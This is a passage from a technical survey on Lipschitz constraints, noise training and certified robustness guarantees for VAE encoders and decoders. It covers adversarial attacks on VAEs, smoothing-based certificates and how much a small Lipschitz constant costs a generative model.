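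The penalty that made forecasts worse in Osipov's experiment, described earlier, pushes ‖Jv‖ towards 1 for random unit vectors v. Osipov also tested a penalty that pushes JᵀJ towards the identity, which makes the decoder nearly preserve small distances, and a penalty on changes in Jv as the code varies. These lowered the average gain to 1.00 and 1.57, respectively, but also made the forecasts worse. The three penalties raised the mean relative error of long forecasts by 0.024 to 0.028. The autoencoders had been matched for reconstruction error, so the penalties probably made the motion in latent space harder to learn.

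A hard constraint on only the first decoder layer did slightly better than no control. After every training step, Osipov replaced that layer's weights with a matrix with orthonormal columns. The mean forecast error fell by 0.005, even though the decoder's gain rose from 3.38 to 4.43. The gain could rise because the constraint didn't limit the other layers.

### Why latent noise acts as a Jacobian penalty

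Training the decoder on noisy codes has a similar effect without computing any Jacobian. Suppose the decoder g should turn the code z into the image x. Add noise σε to the code, where ε is standard Gaussian, and write r = g(z) − x for the error without noise. For small σ,

g(z + σε) − x ≈ r + σJε + (σ²/2)h,

where h collects the second-order terms. Squaring the length and averaging over ε removes the term 2σr·Jε, because ε has mean zero. This leaves

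E‖g(z + σε) − x‖² ≈ ‖r‖² + σ² E‖Jε‖² + σ² r·E[h].

The last term is small if the decoder already reconstructs well, because r is then small. For the middle term, E[εεᵀ] is the identity matrix, so

E‖Jε‖² = tr(JᵀJ) = the sum of the squared singular values of J.

Training on codes with added noise of standard deviation σ adds a penalty of about σ² times the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, which is the sum of its squared singular values. If the singular values are 5 and 1 and σ = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.01 × (25 + 1) = 0.26.

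The penalty limits the sum of the squared singular values, not the largest one. The earlier decoder with one singular value of 20 and 127 of 1 has the same penalty as a decoder with 128 singular values of 2.03. The derivation also holds only for the codes used in training and for noise small enough for the approximation to hold.

The form of the penalty depends on the loss. Sun, Miao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Geometry-Aware Neural Optimizer for Shape Optimization and Inversion* that, for a single output f and an absolute-error loss, the noise adds at most about σ√(2/π)‖∇f‖ to the loss, which depends on the gradient norm rather than its square. If a = σ‖∇f‖, the noise adds 0.80a when the output was exactly right, but only about 0.02a when it was already wrong by 2a. The noise therefore does little to flatten the decoder where the fit is poor.

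### Noise training for images and shapes

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* on an autoencoder whose codes come mostly from DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model. The code of a 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 numbers, as many as the image itself. Such a large latent space has many directions that no real image uses, and they suggest that the decoder responds too strongly to errors in those directions.

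The decoder was fine-tuned with noise, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of its reconstructions was measured. For pixels between 0 and 1, PSNR is −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared error, so a higher PSNR means a smaller error.

| Decoder | Clean code | Noise of 0.1 | Noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.32 | 17.72 | 13.68 |
| Fine-tuned with noise of 0.1 | 25.45 | 23.56 | 19.98 |
| Fine-tuned with random noise from 0 to 0.2 | 30.91 | 23.78 | 21.61 |

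Varying the noise level kept most of the quality on clean codes, while fixing it reduced quality by almost 7 decibels. Liu and colleagues attribute that loss to the decoder not using fine detail in the code.

These figures give a rough range for the change in sensitivity. A PSNR of 32.32 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.024, and 17.72 to an error of 0.130. By the triangle inequality, noise of 0.1 changed the original decoder's output by 0.106 to 0.154 per pixel value, a gain of about 1.1 to 1.5. After fine-tuning with random noise levels, the gain was about 0.4 to 0.9. These gains are for random noise, so the gain in the most sensitive direction could still be much larger.

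The fine-tuned decoder also worked well with a diffusion model. Image quality improved when Liu and colleagues added noise to the generated codes before decoding, up to a level of about 0.08. The final FID was 2.42, slightly worse than the 2.23 they measured for VA-VAE. Their model did better on a similar score based on DINOv2 features, at 58.2 against 74.3, but it may have an advantage on that score because it is built on DINOv3.

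Sun and colleagues used noise training for three-dimensional shapes. Their decoder takes a latent code and a point in space and returns the point's distance from the surface, negative for points inside. Training with noise made the measured gradients with respect to the code much smaller. When they added noise of 0.05 to the code of a test car, an ordinary decoder badly deformed the mirrors and door handles, while theirs largely preserved them. They then adjusted codes to reduce air resistance, which lowered the drag of two cars by 6.6% and 7.0% in detailed flow simulations.

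The researchers also show how a true bound would limit changes in shape. If the output's gradient has length at most L with respect to the code, and at least m with respect to position near the surface, a small latent step of length s moves the surface by at most about Ls/m. But the theorem assumes that L is known. Noise training lowers the measured gradients but does not establish a value of L for the codes in between.

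### Adversarial training of an encoder

If the perturbation is in the input image, it makes sense to train the encoder instead. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this for SD-VAE in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* and called the result SRL-VAE. At each training step, an attack changes every pixel by up to 8/255 to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. The encoder then learns to reconstruct the original image from the attacked one. A second loss term keeps its codes for clean images close to those of the old encoder, so the frozen decoder and existing diffusion models still work. Training took about seven hours on four GPUs.

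On clean COCO photographs, PSNR rose from 23.68 to 24.46, but a measure of perceived similarity became slightly worse. On images altered by PhotoGuard, a tool that protects photographs from AI editing, PSNR rose from 19.67 to 27.23. The new encoder also made edits of protected images much closer to edits of the originals, so it largely defeats the protection.

SRL-VAE has no certified bound. Its training minimizes the damage from the attacks that a ten-step search finds, and a stronger method, such as GRILL, might find more damaging attacks.

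## Guaranteeing a VAE's reconstruction when its input is perturbed

When someone alters a VAE's input image, the change passes through the encoder, combines with random noise in the latent space, and passes through the decoder. A guarantee for the reconstruction must cover all three steps. Barrett and colleagues proved such a guarantee, which developers can set before training by choosing the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder. Norms in this section are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

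### Two attacks on a VAE

The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a setting that Kos, Fischer and Song studied. A sender compresses an image into a latent code, and a receiver decodes it. An attacker who slightly alters the image before compression can make the receiver see a different picture.

The latent space attack starts from a target image t. It searches for a perturbation δ, of length at most some limit, that makes the encoder's distribution for x + δ as close as possible to its distribution for t. The attack measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If the two Gaussians have the same standard deviations σⱼ, it equals

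½ Σⱼ (μⱼ(x + δ) − μⱼ(t))²/σⱼ²,

so the attack pulls the encoder's mean towards the target's mean. According to the review, this was the most effective of the three attacks that Kos and colleagues tried. Attacking the reconstruction directly was the slowest, because it requires decoding at every step. In an example from *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019), a perturbed photograph of Hugh Jackman comes out of an ordinary VAE as Anna Wintour.

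A Lipschitz bound b on the encoder's mean limits this attack. If the means of the original and the target are a distance D apart, the perturbation must have length at least D/b to move the original's mean to the target's.

The maximum damage attack has no target and, like the attacks in the section on measurement, moves the reconstruction as far as possible. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* to test a definition of robustness. Other papers use the name differently. For example, the attack in *Adversarial Robustness of VAEs across Intersectional Subgroups* (2024) maximises the change in the latent distribution without using the decoder.

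A guarantee against maximum damage attacks also covers targeted attacks, because if no perturbation of a given length can move the reconstruction by more than r, none can move it to a target further away than r.

### Robustness with a stated probability

Because a VAE's reconstructions are random, Barrett and colleagues use a criterion from Camuto and colleagues that includes a probability. Let f(x) be the random reconstruction of x. The VAE is (r, ε)-robust to a perturbation δ if

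P(‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ r) > ε.

Here ε is the required probability, so a larger ε makes the criterion stricter. Earlier sections used ε for Gaussian noise, which is n below. The robustness margin at x is the largest R such that the VAE is (r, ε)-robust to every perturbation shorter than R. For example, with r = 8 and ε = 0.5, a margin of 0.2 means that for any perturbation shorter than 0.2, the two reconstructions are more likely than not to be within 8 of each other.

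The probability is taken only over the VAE's own noise. The attacker may choose the worst perturbation, but must choose it before the noise is drawn.

### Deriving the margin

Suppose the decoder has Lipschitz constant at most a, the encoder's mean has Lipschitz constant at most b, and the noise has the same standard deviations σ for every image. The codes for the original and perturbed images are

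z = μ(x) + σ⊙n and z′ = μ(x + δ) + σ⊙n′,

where n and n′ are independent standard Gaussian vectors. The derivation has three steps.

1. Bound the expected squared distance between the codes. The noise has mean zero, so the cross term vanishes, and coordinate j of σ⊙(n′ − n) has variance 2σⱼ². Therefore E‖z′ − z‖² = ‖μ(x + δ) − μ(x)‖² + 2‖σ‖² ≤ b²‖δ‖² + 2‖σ‖².
2. Apply Markov's inequality, which says that a nonnegative random quantity exceeds a threshold T with probability at most its mean divided by T. The reconstructions can differ by more than r only if the codes differ by more than r/a. The probability of this is at most (b²‖δ‖² + 2‖σ‖²)/(r/a)².
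3. Require this probability to be less than 1 − ε, and solve for ‖δ‖.

Barrett and colleagues use 4‖σ‖² where this derivation has 2‖σ‖², because their proof starts from a looser inequality that also covers noise that varies with the input. Their certified margin is

R ≥ √((1 − ε)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²) / b.

With r = 8, ε = 0.5, ‖σ‖ = 0.1 and a = b = 5, the expression under the root is 0.5 × 1.6² − 0.04 = 1.24, so the margin is 1.114/5, or about 0.22. Doubling both constants to 10 reduces the expression to 0.5 × 0.8² − 0.04 = 0.28 and the margin to about 0.05, less than a quarter of its previous value. If ‖σ‖ is at least r√(1 − ε)/(2a), which is 0.28 for a = 10, the formula gives no margin.

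### Noise that depends on the input

In most VAEs, the encoder also chooses the standard deviations, so a perturbation can change them. Suppose the function σ(x) has Lipschitz constant at most c, and write s = ‖σ(x)‖ and t = ‖δ‖. The noise at the perturbed image then satisfies ‖σ(x + δ)‖ ≤ s + ct, and the expected squared distance between the codes is at most

b²t² + (s + ct)² + s² = (b² + c²)t² + 2cst + 2s².

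Setting this equal to (1 − ε)(r/a)² gives a quadratic equation in t. Its positive root is the certified margin:

t = [−cs + √(c²s² + (b² + c²)((1 − ε)(r/a)² − 2s²))] / (b² + c²).

This margin holds only for the image x, because s depends on x. For r = 8, ε = 0.5 and s = 0.1, the margin is 0.149 if all three constants are 5 and 0.034 if all three are 10.

The corresponding formula in Barrett and colleagues' Lemma 2 appears to be missing a square. Their proof correctly sets up a quadratic with the term 4‖σ(x)‖², but the printed solution has 4‖σ(x)‖. Restoring the square gives margins of 0.139 and 0.029 in the two examples, while the printed formula gives 0.114 in the first and no margin in the second. When ‖σ(x)‖ is below 1, as in these examples, the error only makes the margin too small. When it is above 1, the printed margin can be larger than the proof supports. The formula for fixed noise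 does not have this error.

### Sharper bounds on the noise

Markov's inequality uses only an average, so it is weak when ε is close to 1. For ε = 0.99 and constants of 5, the fixed-noise formula certifies nothing. Barrett and colleagues therefore derive a second margin from the triangle inequality:

‖z′ − z‖ ≤ b‖δ‖ + ‖σ⊙(n′ − n)‖.

The reconstruction stays within r if the noise term is at most r/a − b‖δ‖. The proof bounds the probability that the noise term is larger using the chi-squared distribution, which describes the sum of the squares of independent standard Gaussians and has an upper tail that shrinks exponentially. With ten latent coordinates, this gives a margin of about 0.13 for ε = 0.99. For ε = 0.5, it gives 0.18, less than the 0.22 from Markov's inequality. The theorem allows the larger of the two margins.

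The second margin is still looser than it has to be, because the proof treats every coordinate as if it carried the whole of the noise. If the ten standard deviations are equal, ‖σ⊙(n′ − n)‖² is exactly 2‖σ‖²/10 times a chi-squared variable with ten degrees of freedom. With probability 0.99, that variable is at most 23.2, so the noise term has length at most 0.215. Call this length q. The margin is then

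(r/a − q)/b = (1.6 − 0.215)/5 ≈ 0.28,

which is larger than the published margin for ε = 0.5, although it holds with probability 0.99.

The bound on the decoder's Lipschitz constant is also looser than necessary. The decoders in the experiments end in a sigmoid, whose slope is at most 1/4, but the method treats it as 1. A decoder built to have a Lipschitz constant of 5 therefore has a constant of at most 1.25. Using this value raises the margin from 0.28 to 1.24.

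Decoding from the encoder's mean, without sampling, removes the noise term, so the margin becomes r/(ab) and the guarantee is deterministic instead of probabilistic. Barrett and colleagues keep the sampling because a later task may depend on it.

The table compares their margins for ε = 0.5 with sharper margins for ε = 0.99, which use the exact noise distribution and the sigmoid's slope. All the margins assume ‖σ‖ = 0.1, spread equally over ten coordinates.

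| Allowed change r | Constants of 5: published | Constants of 5: sharper | Constants of 10: published | Constants of 10: sharper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.22 | 1.24 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.28 | none | 0.06 |

### Comparing certified margins with attacks

Barrett and colleagues tested the guarantee on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of small clothing images. They used separate three-layer, fully connected networks for the encoder's mean, its standard deviation and the decoder, with 512 units per hidden layer. Björck orthonormalization and GroupSort, described in the last section, kept each network's Lipschitz constant at or below a chosen value. They trained the networks on a 2017 laptop.

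To estimate the true margin at an image, they began with a large perturbation size and ran the maximum damage attack several times from random starting points. After each attack, they drew many pairs of reconstructions and counted how many pairs were within r of each other. If the share was ε or less for any attack, they reduced the perturbation size and tried again. The estimate is the first size at which every attack failed.

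With r = 8 and ε = 0.5, the estimated margin was larger than the certified margin in every case. This agrees with the theorem but is a weak test of it, because a weak attack makes the estimated margin too large.

The certified margins were often much smaller than the estimates. In one illustration, a constrained VAE still reconstructed its digits well under maximum damage attacks of length up to 3, while an ordinary VAE did not. The largest margin in the table is 0.22. Part of the gap comes from slack in the formula, and part may come from attacks that were too weak.

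The Lipschitz constants affected the estimated margins far more than the noise did. The formula shows the same pattern when the noise is small. With constants of 5, raising ‖σ‖ from 0.06 to 0.25 lowers the certified margin only from 0.225 to 0.203.

The useful constants were between about 5 and 10. Below 5, reconstructions became too poor, and above 10, the VAEs were about as easy to attack as ordinary ones. Within this range, smaller constants gave larger margins but a lower likelihood for the reconstructions. The constraint also made the encoder spread its codes more widely, which the next section discusses.

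### What a distance of 8 allows

A tolerance of r = 8 is very loose for MNIST. Two average digits with no stroke in common differ by about 200 in the ℓ1 norm, as noted earlier, so their Euclidean distance is at most about √200, or 14. Real digits overlap and have grey edges, and two chosen at random are typically about 10 apart. A reconstruction can therefore move most of the way to an unrelated digit without violating the guarantee. With ε = 0.5, almost half of the reconstructions can move even further.

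Similar digits are much less than 10 apart. Closing the open top of a 4 to make a 9 might take 12 white pixels, a distance of about 3.5. Even a blank image is at most √60, or about 7.7, from a thin 1 whose pixel values add up to 60.

The perturbations the guarantee covers are small by comparison. A margin of 0.22 covers a change of about two grey levels in every pixel, and a margin of 0.05 covers about half a grey level. Ordinary image files cannot record such a small uniform change, although they can record a larger change in a few pixels. The sharper margin of 1.24 is more useful because it covers a change of 11 grey levels in every pixel, or one pixel flipped from black to white.

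A smaller r makes the guarantee more meaningful, but pixel distance still doesn't match changes in what the image shows. Suppose an image contains a white vertical stroke 20 pixels high and 2 pixels wide. Erasing the stroke changes 40 pixels, a distance of 6.3, while moving it sideways by 2 pixels changes 80 pixels, a distance of 8.9. With r = 8, the guarantee therefore allows the stroke to disappear but not to shift slightly. Lowering r to 6 rules out both changes, but even r = 2 allows the four flipped pixels in the earlier example and still rules out harmless shifts of a whole digit.

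Pixel distance is still the right measure for some purposes. If a VAE compresses sensor readings or simulation results, each output is a physical quantity, and an engineer can often say how large an error is acceptable. A distance that reflects what people notice would be better for photographs and handwriting, but a Euclidean Lipschitz bound on the decoder doesn't provide one.

### Certifying the likelihood instead

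An earlier method, from *Provably robust deep generative models* (Condessa and Kolter, 2020), avoids choosing r by instead certifying the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a lower bound on the log probability that a VAE assigns to an image. The ELBO is a reconstruction term, which is higher when the reconstruction is more accurate, minus the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and a standard Gaussian. An attacker who lowers the ELBO makes a normal image appear improbable under the model.

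The method starts with a box containing every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a chosen radius. It passes the box through the encoder, adds the sampled noise, and passes the result through the decoder, as in the box method described earlier. The resulting ranges give a lower limit on the ELBO for every image in the box. Training then maximises this limit instead of the ordinary ELBO.

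The table shows the results on test images. Higher values are better, and each certified value covers perturbations up to the training radius.

| Training radius per pixel | MNIST: clean ELBO | MNIST: certified | CIFAR-10: clean ELBO | CIFAR-10: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary VAE) | −28.4 | – | −76.1 | – |
| 0.01 | −32.4 | −36.1 | −92.7 | −111.6 |
| 0.1 | −43.4 | −54.5 | −138.6 | −296.5 |

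For a set of MNIST digits, an attack with radius 0.1 lowered the ordinary VAE's ELBO from −28.3 to −114.0. For the VAE trained with radius 0.1, the ELBO fell only from −41.3 to −50.1. But this VAE generated less sharp images, and the CIFAR-10 version produced only blurs.

A radius of 0.1 includes perturbations of Euclidean length up to 2.8, much longer than Barrett and colleagues' margins, but perturbations that long must be spread over many pixels. Because the ELBO includes the reconstruction error, the guarantee limits how far the output is, on average, from the perturbed input. It doesn't separately limit how far the output is from the original reconstruction.

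### How noise can replace a decoder bound

In Barrett and colleagues' formula, noise in the latent code only reduces the margin, but Camuto and colleagues had earlier concluded that more noise can make a VAE more robust. The two results depend on different assumptions about the decoder.

Camuto and colleagues assume nothing about how steep the decoder is. They start from the probability p that, without a perturbation, a sampled code decodes to within r of the reconstruction from the encoder's mean. The codes that do so form some region of the latent space, and a perturbation moves the Gaussian relative to this region. Let Φ(u) be the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below u. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every coordinate and its mean moves by a distance d, the region's probability is still at least

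Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

whatever its shape. The worst case is a region with a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. The probability stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so more noise allows the mean to move further.

To turn this into a margin for the image, Camuto and colleagues divide by the Frobenius norm of the encoder's Jacobian J at x:

R ≈ minⱼ σⱼ · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖_F.

This is an approximation, because the Jacobian can change between x and the perturbed image. It is exact for a ReLU encoder if the margin is small enough that the encoder stays linear within it. The formula also ignores changes in σ. The researchers justified this by attacking the mean and the standard deviation separately on three data sets and finding that most of the damage came through the mean.

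With fixed noise, dividing by a certified bound b on the encoder mean's Lipschitz constant removes the approximation. This requires no bound on the decoder, although p still has to be estimated by sampling. In the earlier example, each coordinate has σ = 0.032. If p = 0.999 and b = 5, the margin is 0.032 × 3.09/5, or about 0.02, a tenth of the margin from the decoder bound. If σ were 0.5 and p stayed the same, the margin would be 0.31. But more noise also makes reconstructions vary more, which lowers p, and there is no margin once p falls below one half.

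In tests on MNIST with r = 4, Camuto and colleagues added constants of up to 1 to the encoder's standard deviations, and the estimated margins grew. They found a similar effect in the β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term in the training objective by β. A larger β increased the noise and shrank the encoder's Jacobian, and both changes enlarged the margin. But too large a β ruined the reconstructions. Penalising the Jacobian directly made the VAE a worse generative model.

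### Averaging over noisy inputs

Randomized smoothing appeared earlier as a vote over noisy latent codes. The same argument works when the noise is added to the input, so this method needs no bound on the encoder either. Brau and colleagues explain that if a function f takes values between 0 and 1, and F(x) is its average when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to x, then Φ⁻¹(F(x)) has Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ. This holds for any network, including one with attention and normalization layers.

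The simplest extension to images is to average the outputs. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) does this for predicted paths of movement. The averaged output also has a bounded Lipschitz constant if the outputs are bounded. Suppose the outputs span at most a width D in every direction. When the input moves by a distance d, the probability of any event under the noise changes by at most d/(σ√(2π)), so the average output moves by at most

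D d/(σ√(2π)).

For 784 pixels between 0 and 1, D = 28 and the Lipschitz constant is at most 11.2/σ. To match a VAE whose encoder and decoder each have constant 5, for a product of 25, the noise must have a standard deviation of 0.45 per pixel. This noise typically has length 12.5, which is more than the distance between two different digits. An average of images can also be a blur that resembles none of them.

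Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, return one typical output instead of an average. Their procedure works with any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, at least approximately:

1. Run the network on many noisy copies of the input. Choose the output whose median distance to all the others is smallest.
2. Draw new noisy copies and measure how far their outputs are from the chosen one.
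3. Find a radius R around the chosen output that contains enough of the new outputs. If the perturbation can be as long as σ, this is about 87% of them with the paper's settings. If it can be twice as long, it is about 98%.

The percentages come from the same Gaussian argument and are high enough that, after the perturbation, more than half of the noisy outputs still lie within R of the original centre. Suppose the procedure could find the smallest ball containing at least half of the outputs and return its centre. The new smallest ball would also contain at least half of the perturbed outputs, so it would share a point with the original ball. Its radius could not exceed R, so the two centres would be at most 2R apart. Choosing the centre from the samples is only approximately optimal and raises the limit to 3R. The guarantee holds with probability 99% over the sampling.

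This method can use a distance closer to human perception. Kumar and Goldstein tested it on BigGAN, a generator of 128 × 128 photographs with 128 latent coordinates, using LPIPS, which compares two images by the features a pretrained network extracts from them. Because LPIPS squares the feature differences, it satisfies the triangle inequality only up to a factor of 2, which raises the limit from 3R to 10R. The smoothed images looked much like the originals, but the certificates covered latent perturbations of only 0.01 to 0.05, while a standard Gaussian vector with 128 coordinates typically has length about 11.

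They also certified autoencoders on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for image perturbations of length up to 1. They used total variation distance, which adds up how much the difference between two images varies from pixel to pixel. This distance is zero if every pixel brightens by the same amount, so the guarantee doesn't limit such changes.

Center smoothing needs no special architecture, so it could in principle certify a large VAE that Lipschitz methods can't handle. But it takes a lot of computing time. Kumar and Goldstein normally ran the network 10,000 times to choose an output and a million times to certify it. The guarantee covers only the smoothed network at one input and doesn't provide a Lipschitz constant. For fixed σ, R can't fall below the spread of the noisy outputs, so the certified bound on the output change doesn't shrink to zero as the perturbation does.

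*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) extends smoothing to certify encoders. It defines a robustness score for the encoder's features, proves that Φ⁻¹ of this score has Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ, and uses this to bound how far the direction of the feature vector can change. This bound would suit a system that uses the latent code without decoding it.

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) covers networks with a single numerical output. It uses statistics such as the mean and variance of the output under noise to bound the worst-case change. The method could certify one measured property of a VAE's reconstruction, such as the width of a tumour, which may matter more than the total pixel distance.

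*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) adapts the theory of randomized smoothing from classifiers to generative models that take images and text. According to the paper, certification typically takes tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples, which requires a lot of computation for a large model.

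## What a small constant costs a generative model

A small Lipschitz constant makes a decoder stable but also restricts the distributions it can produce. How much it restricts them depends on the scale of the latent codes, because multiplying all codes by s divides the decoder's constant by s and multiplies the encoder's by s. A decoder with constant 5 can therefore produce any distribution that one with constant 15 can, if its codes are spread three times as widely. Norms in this section are Euclidean.

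### Codes that spread beyond the prior

An ordinary VAE keeps its codes close to the prior, the standard Gaussian from which it draws codes to generate new images. Barrett and colleagues found that their Lipschitz-constrained VAEs spread their codes so widely that the codes barely overlapped with the prior. The bound on the encoder allows this. Two MNIST digits are typically about 10 apart, so an encoder with constant 5 can place their codes up to 50 apart, while two random codes from a ten-dimensional prior are typically only about 4.5 apart.

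The spreading leaves the guarantee for perturbed inputs intact, but it harms generation because most codes drawn from the prior are unlike any the decoder saw in training. It can also turn the latent space into something like a look-up table, in which each image has its own isolated region and the codes in between do not decode to meaningful images.

The KL term in the training objective penalises spreading. Suppose each latent coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 over the whole data set, including the encoder's noise. Multiplying the codes and the noise by s then raises the average KL term by

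(s² − 1)/2 − ln s

per coordinate. For s = 3 and ten coordinates, that is 29. A constrained VAE will pay this price if its reconstruction term improves by more than 29. Barrett and colleagues suspected such a trade-off and gave the KL term more weight, as in a β-VAE. The codes then moved back towards the prior.

If a model generates from a standard Gaussian, the prior fixes the scale of the codes, so rescaling them can't remove the drawback of a small Lipschitz constant.

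### Why separate clusters need a steep decoder

Suppose a decoder has to turn a standard Gaussian into an equal mixture of N(−m, 1) and N(m, 1), two bell curves with few outputs in the gap between them. Half of the codes must decode to negative numbers and half to positive ones, so the output has to cross the gap somewhere. To keep the outputs there few, it must change quickly as the code changes.

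The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality makes this precise. Of all the ways to divide a Gaussian into two halves, a flat cut through the centre has the smallest boundary, measured by the density of codes along it. The argument then takes three steps:

1. A thin layer of thickness t on one side of the boundary contains at least about 0.4t of all codes, where 0.4 is the height of the standard bell curve at its centre.
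2. A decoder with constant L sends this layer to outputs within Lt of zero.
3. The mixture's density at zero is 0.4e^(−m²/2), so the outputs on that side within Lt of zero make up a share of about 0.4e^(−m²/2)Lt.

This share must be at least 0.4t, which gives

L ≥ e^(m²/2).

The minimum is about 90 for m = 3 and 2,981 for m = 4. Extra latent coordinates do not lower this minimum, because the inequality holds in any dimension.

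Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, prove the general result. For two round Gaussian clusters with standard deviation σ, centres a distance d apart and shares λ and 1 − λ, they obtain

L ≥ σ exp(d²/(8σ²) − Φ⁻¹(λ)²/2),

where Φ is again the cumulative probability of a standard Gaussian. Unequal clusters have a lower minimum. With m = 4 and a 1% share for one cluster, the formula gives 199 instead of 2,981. They also prove that when the output is a single number, the increasing map from one Gaussian coordinate has the smallest possible constant. For the equal mixture with m of at least 1, that map's steepest slope is exactly e^(m²/2), so the bound can't be improved.

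An exact match is infeasible for images. If the clusters are noisy copies of two images of digits, a distance of 10 apart, with noise of 0.15 per pixel, the formula gives a required Lipschitz constant of about 10²⁴⁰. If the clusters are completely disconnected, no finite constant is enough.

### The price of an approximate match

A decoder with a smaller constant can still come close to the right distribution. One measure of the error is total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. It is unrelated to the image distance of the same name in the last section. Salmona and colleagues prove that this error is at least Φ(d/(2L)) − ½ for two equal, disconnected clusters a distance d apart.

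They acknowledge that their bounds are not tight, and in this case a short argument roughly doubles the lower bound on the error. Codes that decode to different clusters must be at least d/L apart. If at least half of the codes decode to one cluster, the isoperimetric inequality leaves at most 1 − Φ(d/L) for the other, which should have received half. The error is then at least Φ(d/L) − ½, and the same bound holds if both clusters receive less than half. The table shows both bounds for d = 10.

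| Decoder constant L | Minimum error, published | Minimum error, sharper | Output change allowed for a latent step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 48% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 9.9% | 19% | 2 |
| 100 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 100 |

With L = 5, the best fit nearly leaves out one of the clusters. Raising L to 1,000 means the distribution can be nearly right, but the bound for a step of 0.1 is then too large to rule out any change in a 784-pixel image.

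### What VAEs and GANs do with two clusters

Salmona and colleagues trained a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model on 50,000 samples from the one-dimensional mixture, for a range of m. At m = 10, the VAE generated values in both clusters but also many between them. The GAN left the gap empty but missed parts of the clusters. Its constant was much larger than the VAE's, and both constants fell far below the theoretical minimum as m grew. Both models put about as little probability in the gap as the theorem allows for their constants.

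Lowering the generator's Lipschitz constant made the GAN worse. When spectral normalization capped the constant at 1, the GAN concentrated on a single cluster. A penalty that steered the constant towards 5, 15 or 25 restored the second cluster at the higher settings, but the GAN then became more likely to lose parts of the distribution. The VAE decoder's constant grew only in proportion to its depth, and adding skip connections did not raise it further.

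The pattern was similar for images. When trained on noisy copies of one handwritten 3 and one 7, the VAE and the GAN both failed to reproduce the noisy digits. The diffusion model kept the two digits apart but generated them in the wrong proportions. Every model did better when trained on all the 3s and 7s in MNIST, perhaps because real digits vary enough to partly fill the gap between the two classes. Salmona and colleagues add that it is an open question whether natural images form separate clusters. VAEs and GANs work well on photographs of faces, which may mean that faces do not form separate clusters.

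The diffusion model's network had a fairly small constant, but the sampler applies the network many times, so the constant of the whole process is probably much larger (see the next section).

### Rare, extreme outputs

A Lipschitz decoder also can't produce heavy tails, meaning extreme values whose probability falls off slowly. If f is a single output with Lipschitz constant L and z is a standard Gaussian code, then

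P(|f(z) − E f(z)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2L²)).

With L = 20, the probability that an output is at least 100 from its mean is at most about 7 in a million. For a distance of 200, the bound is about 4 × 10⁻²². A standard Cauchy variable, a common example of a heavy tail, exceeds 100 in absolute value with probability 0.0064 and 200 with probability 0.0032.

Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, use this inequality to refute the common belief that a large enough network can generate any continuous distribution from simple noise. Any finite feed-forward network with ordinary activation functions has some finite Lipschitz constant, so its tails must eventually be light, however much data it has seen. They prove similar results for several other kinds of latent code:

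- Codes drawn uniformly from a sphere also give tails that shrink like exp(−t²/C).
- Codes with a log-concave density, such as a uniform density on a cube, give tails that shrink at least like exp(−t/C).
- For diffusion models, they combine the starting noise and the noise added at every step into one long Gaussian vector. The output is a Lipschitz function of that vector, with a constant of at most the product of the constants of the steps.

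For networks with p outputs, their theorem replaces L² with a multiple of pL². The factor p is unnecessary because the output's component along any fixed direction also has constant L, so the inequality above applies to it.

Tam and Dunson trained GANs and a diffusion model on 10,000 samples from a two-dimensional Cauchy distribution. The models matched the centre but generated no outliers. A GAN trained on 4,096 days of returns for two American stock indices reproduced the correlation between them but underestimated the large moves.

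The theorem alone does not explain these failures. About one Cauchy value in 10,000 exceeds 6,366 in absolute value. By the inequality, a generator centred on zero needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 1,430 to exceed that value as often. A constant of about 26,000 is enough to reproduce one Cauchy coordinate exactly up to 6,366. Such a network exists, so training must have failed to find it. A decoder whose constant is limited to 20, however, cannot produce outliers this large at the required rate, however it is trained.

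This limitation matters for financial returns and for physical quantities with rare extremes, but matters little for images, because pixel values are bounded. Tam and Dunson recommend developing latent distributions that suit heavy-tailed data. If the latent codes follow a Cauchy distribution, even the identity map, whose Lipschitz constant is 1, produces heavy-tailed outputs.

### When the decoder ignores its code

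A decoder can also be too insensitive. In posterior collapse, the posterior, which is the encoder's distribution of codes given an image, is close to the prior for every image, so the code carries almost no information about the image. Suppose a decoder has one latent coordinate z with a standard Gaussian prior, and outputs κz plus standard Gaussian noise. Given an output x, the posterior has mean κx/(1 + κ²) and variance 1/(1 + κ²). With κ = 0.1, the variance is 0.99 and the posterior is nearly the prior. With κ = 3, the variance is 0.1 and the output carries a lot of information about the code.

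An upper bound on sensitivity does nothing to prevent collapse, since a constant decoder satisfies any such bound. Kinoshita, Oono and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Posterior Collapse by an Inverse Lipschitz Constraint on the Decoder Network*, therefore impose a lower bound. A function g is inverse Lipschitz with constant κ if

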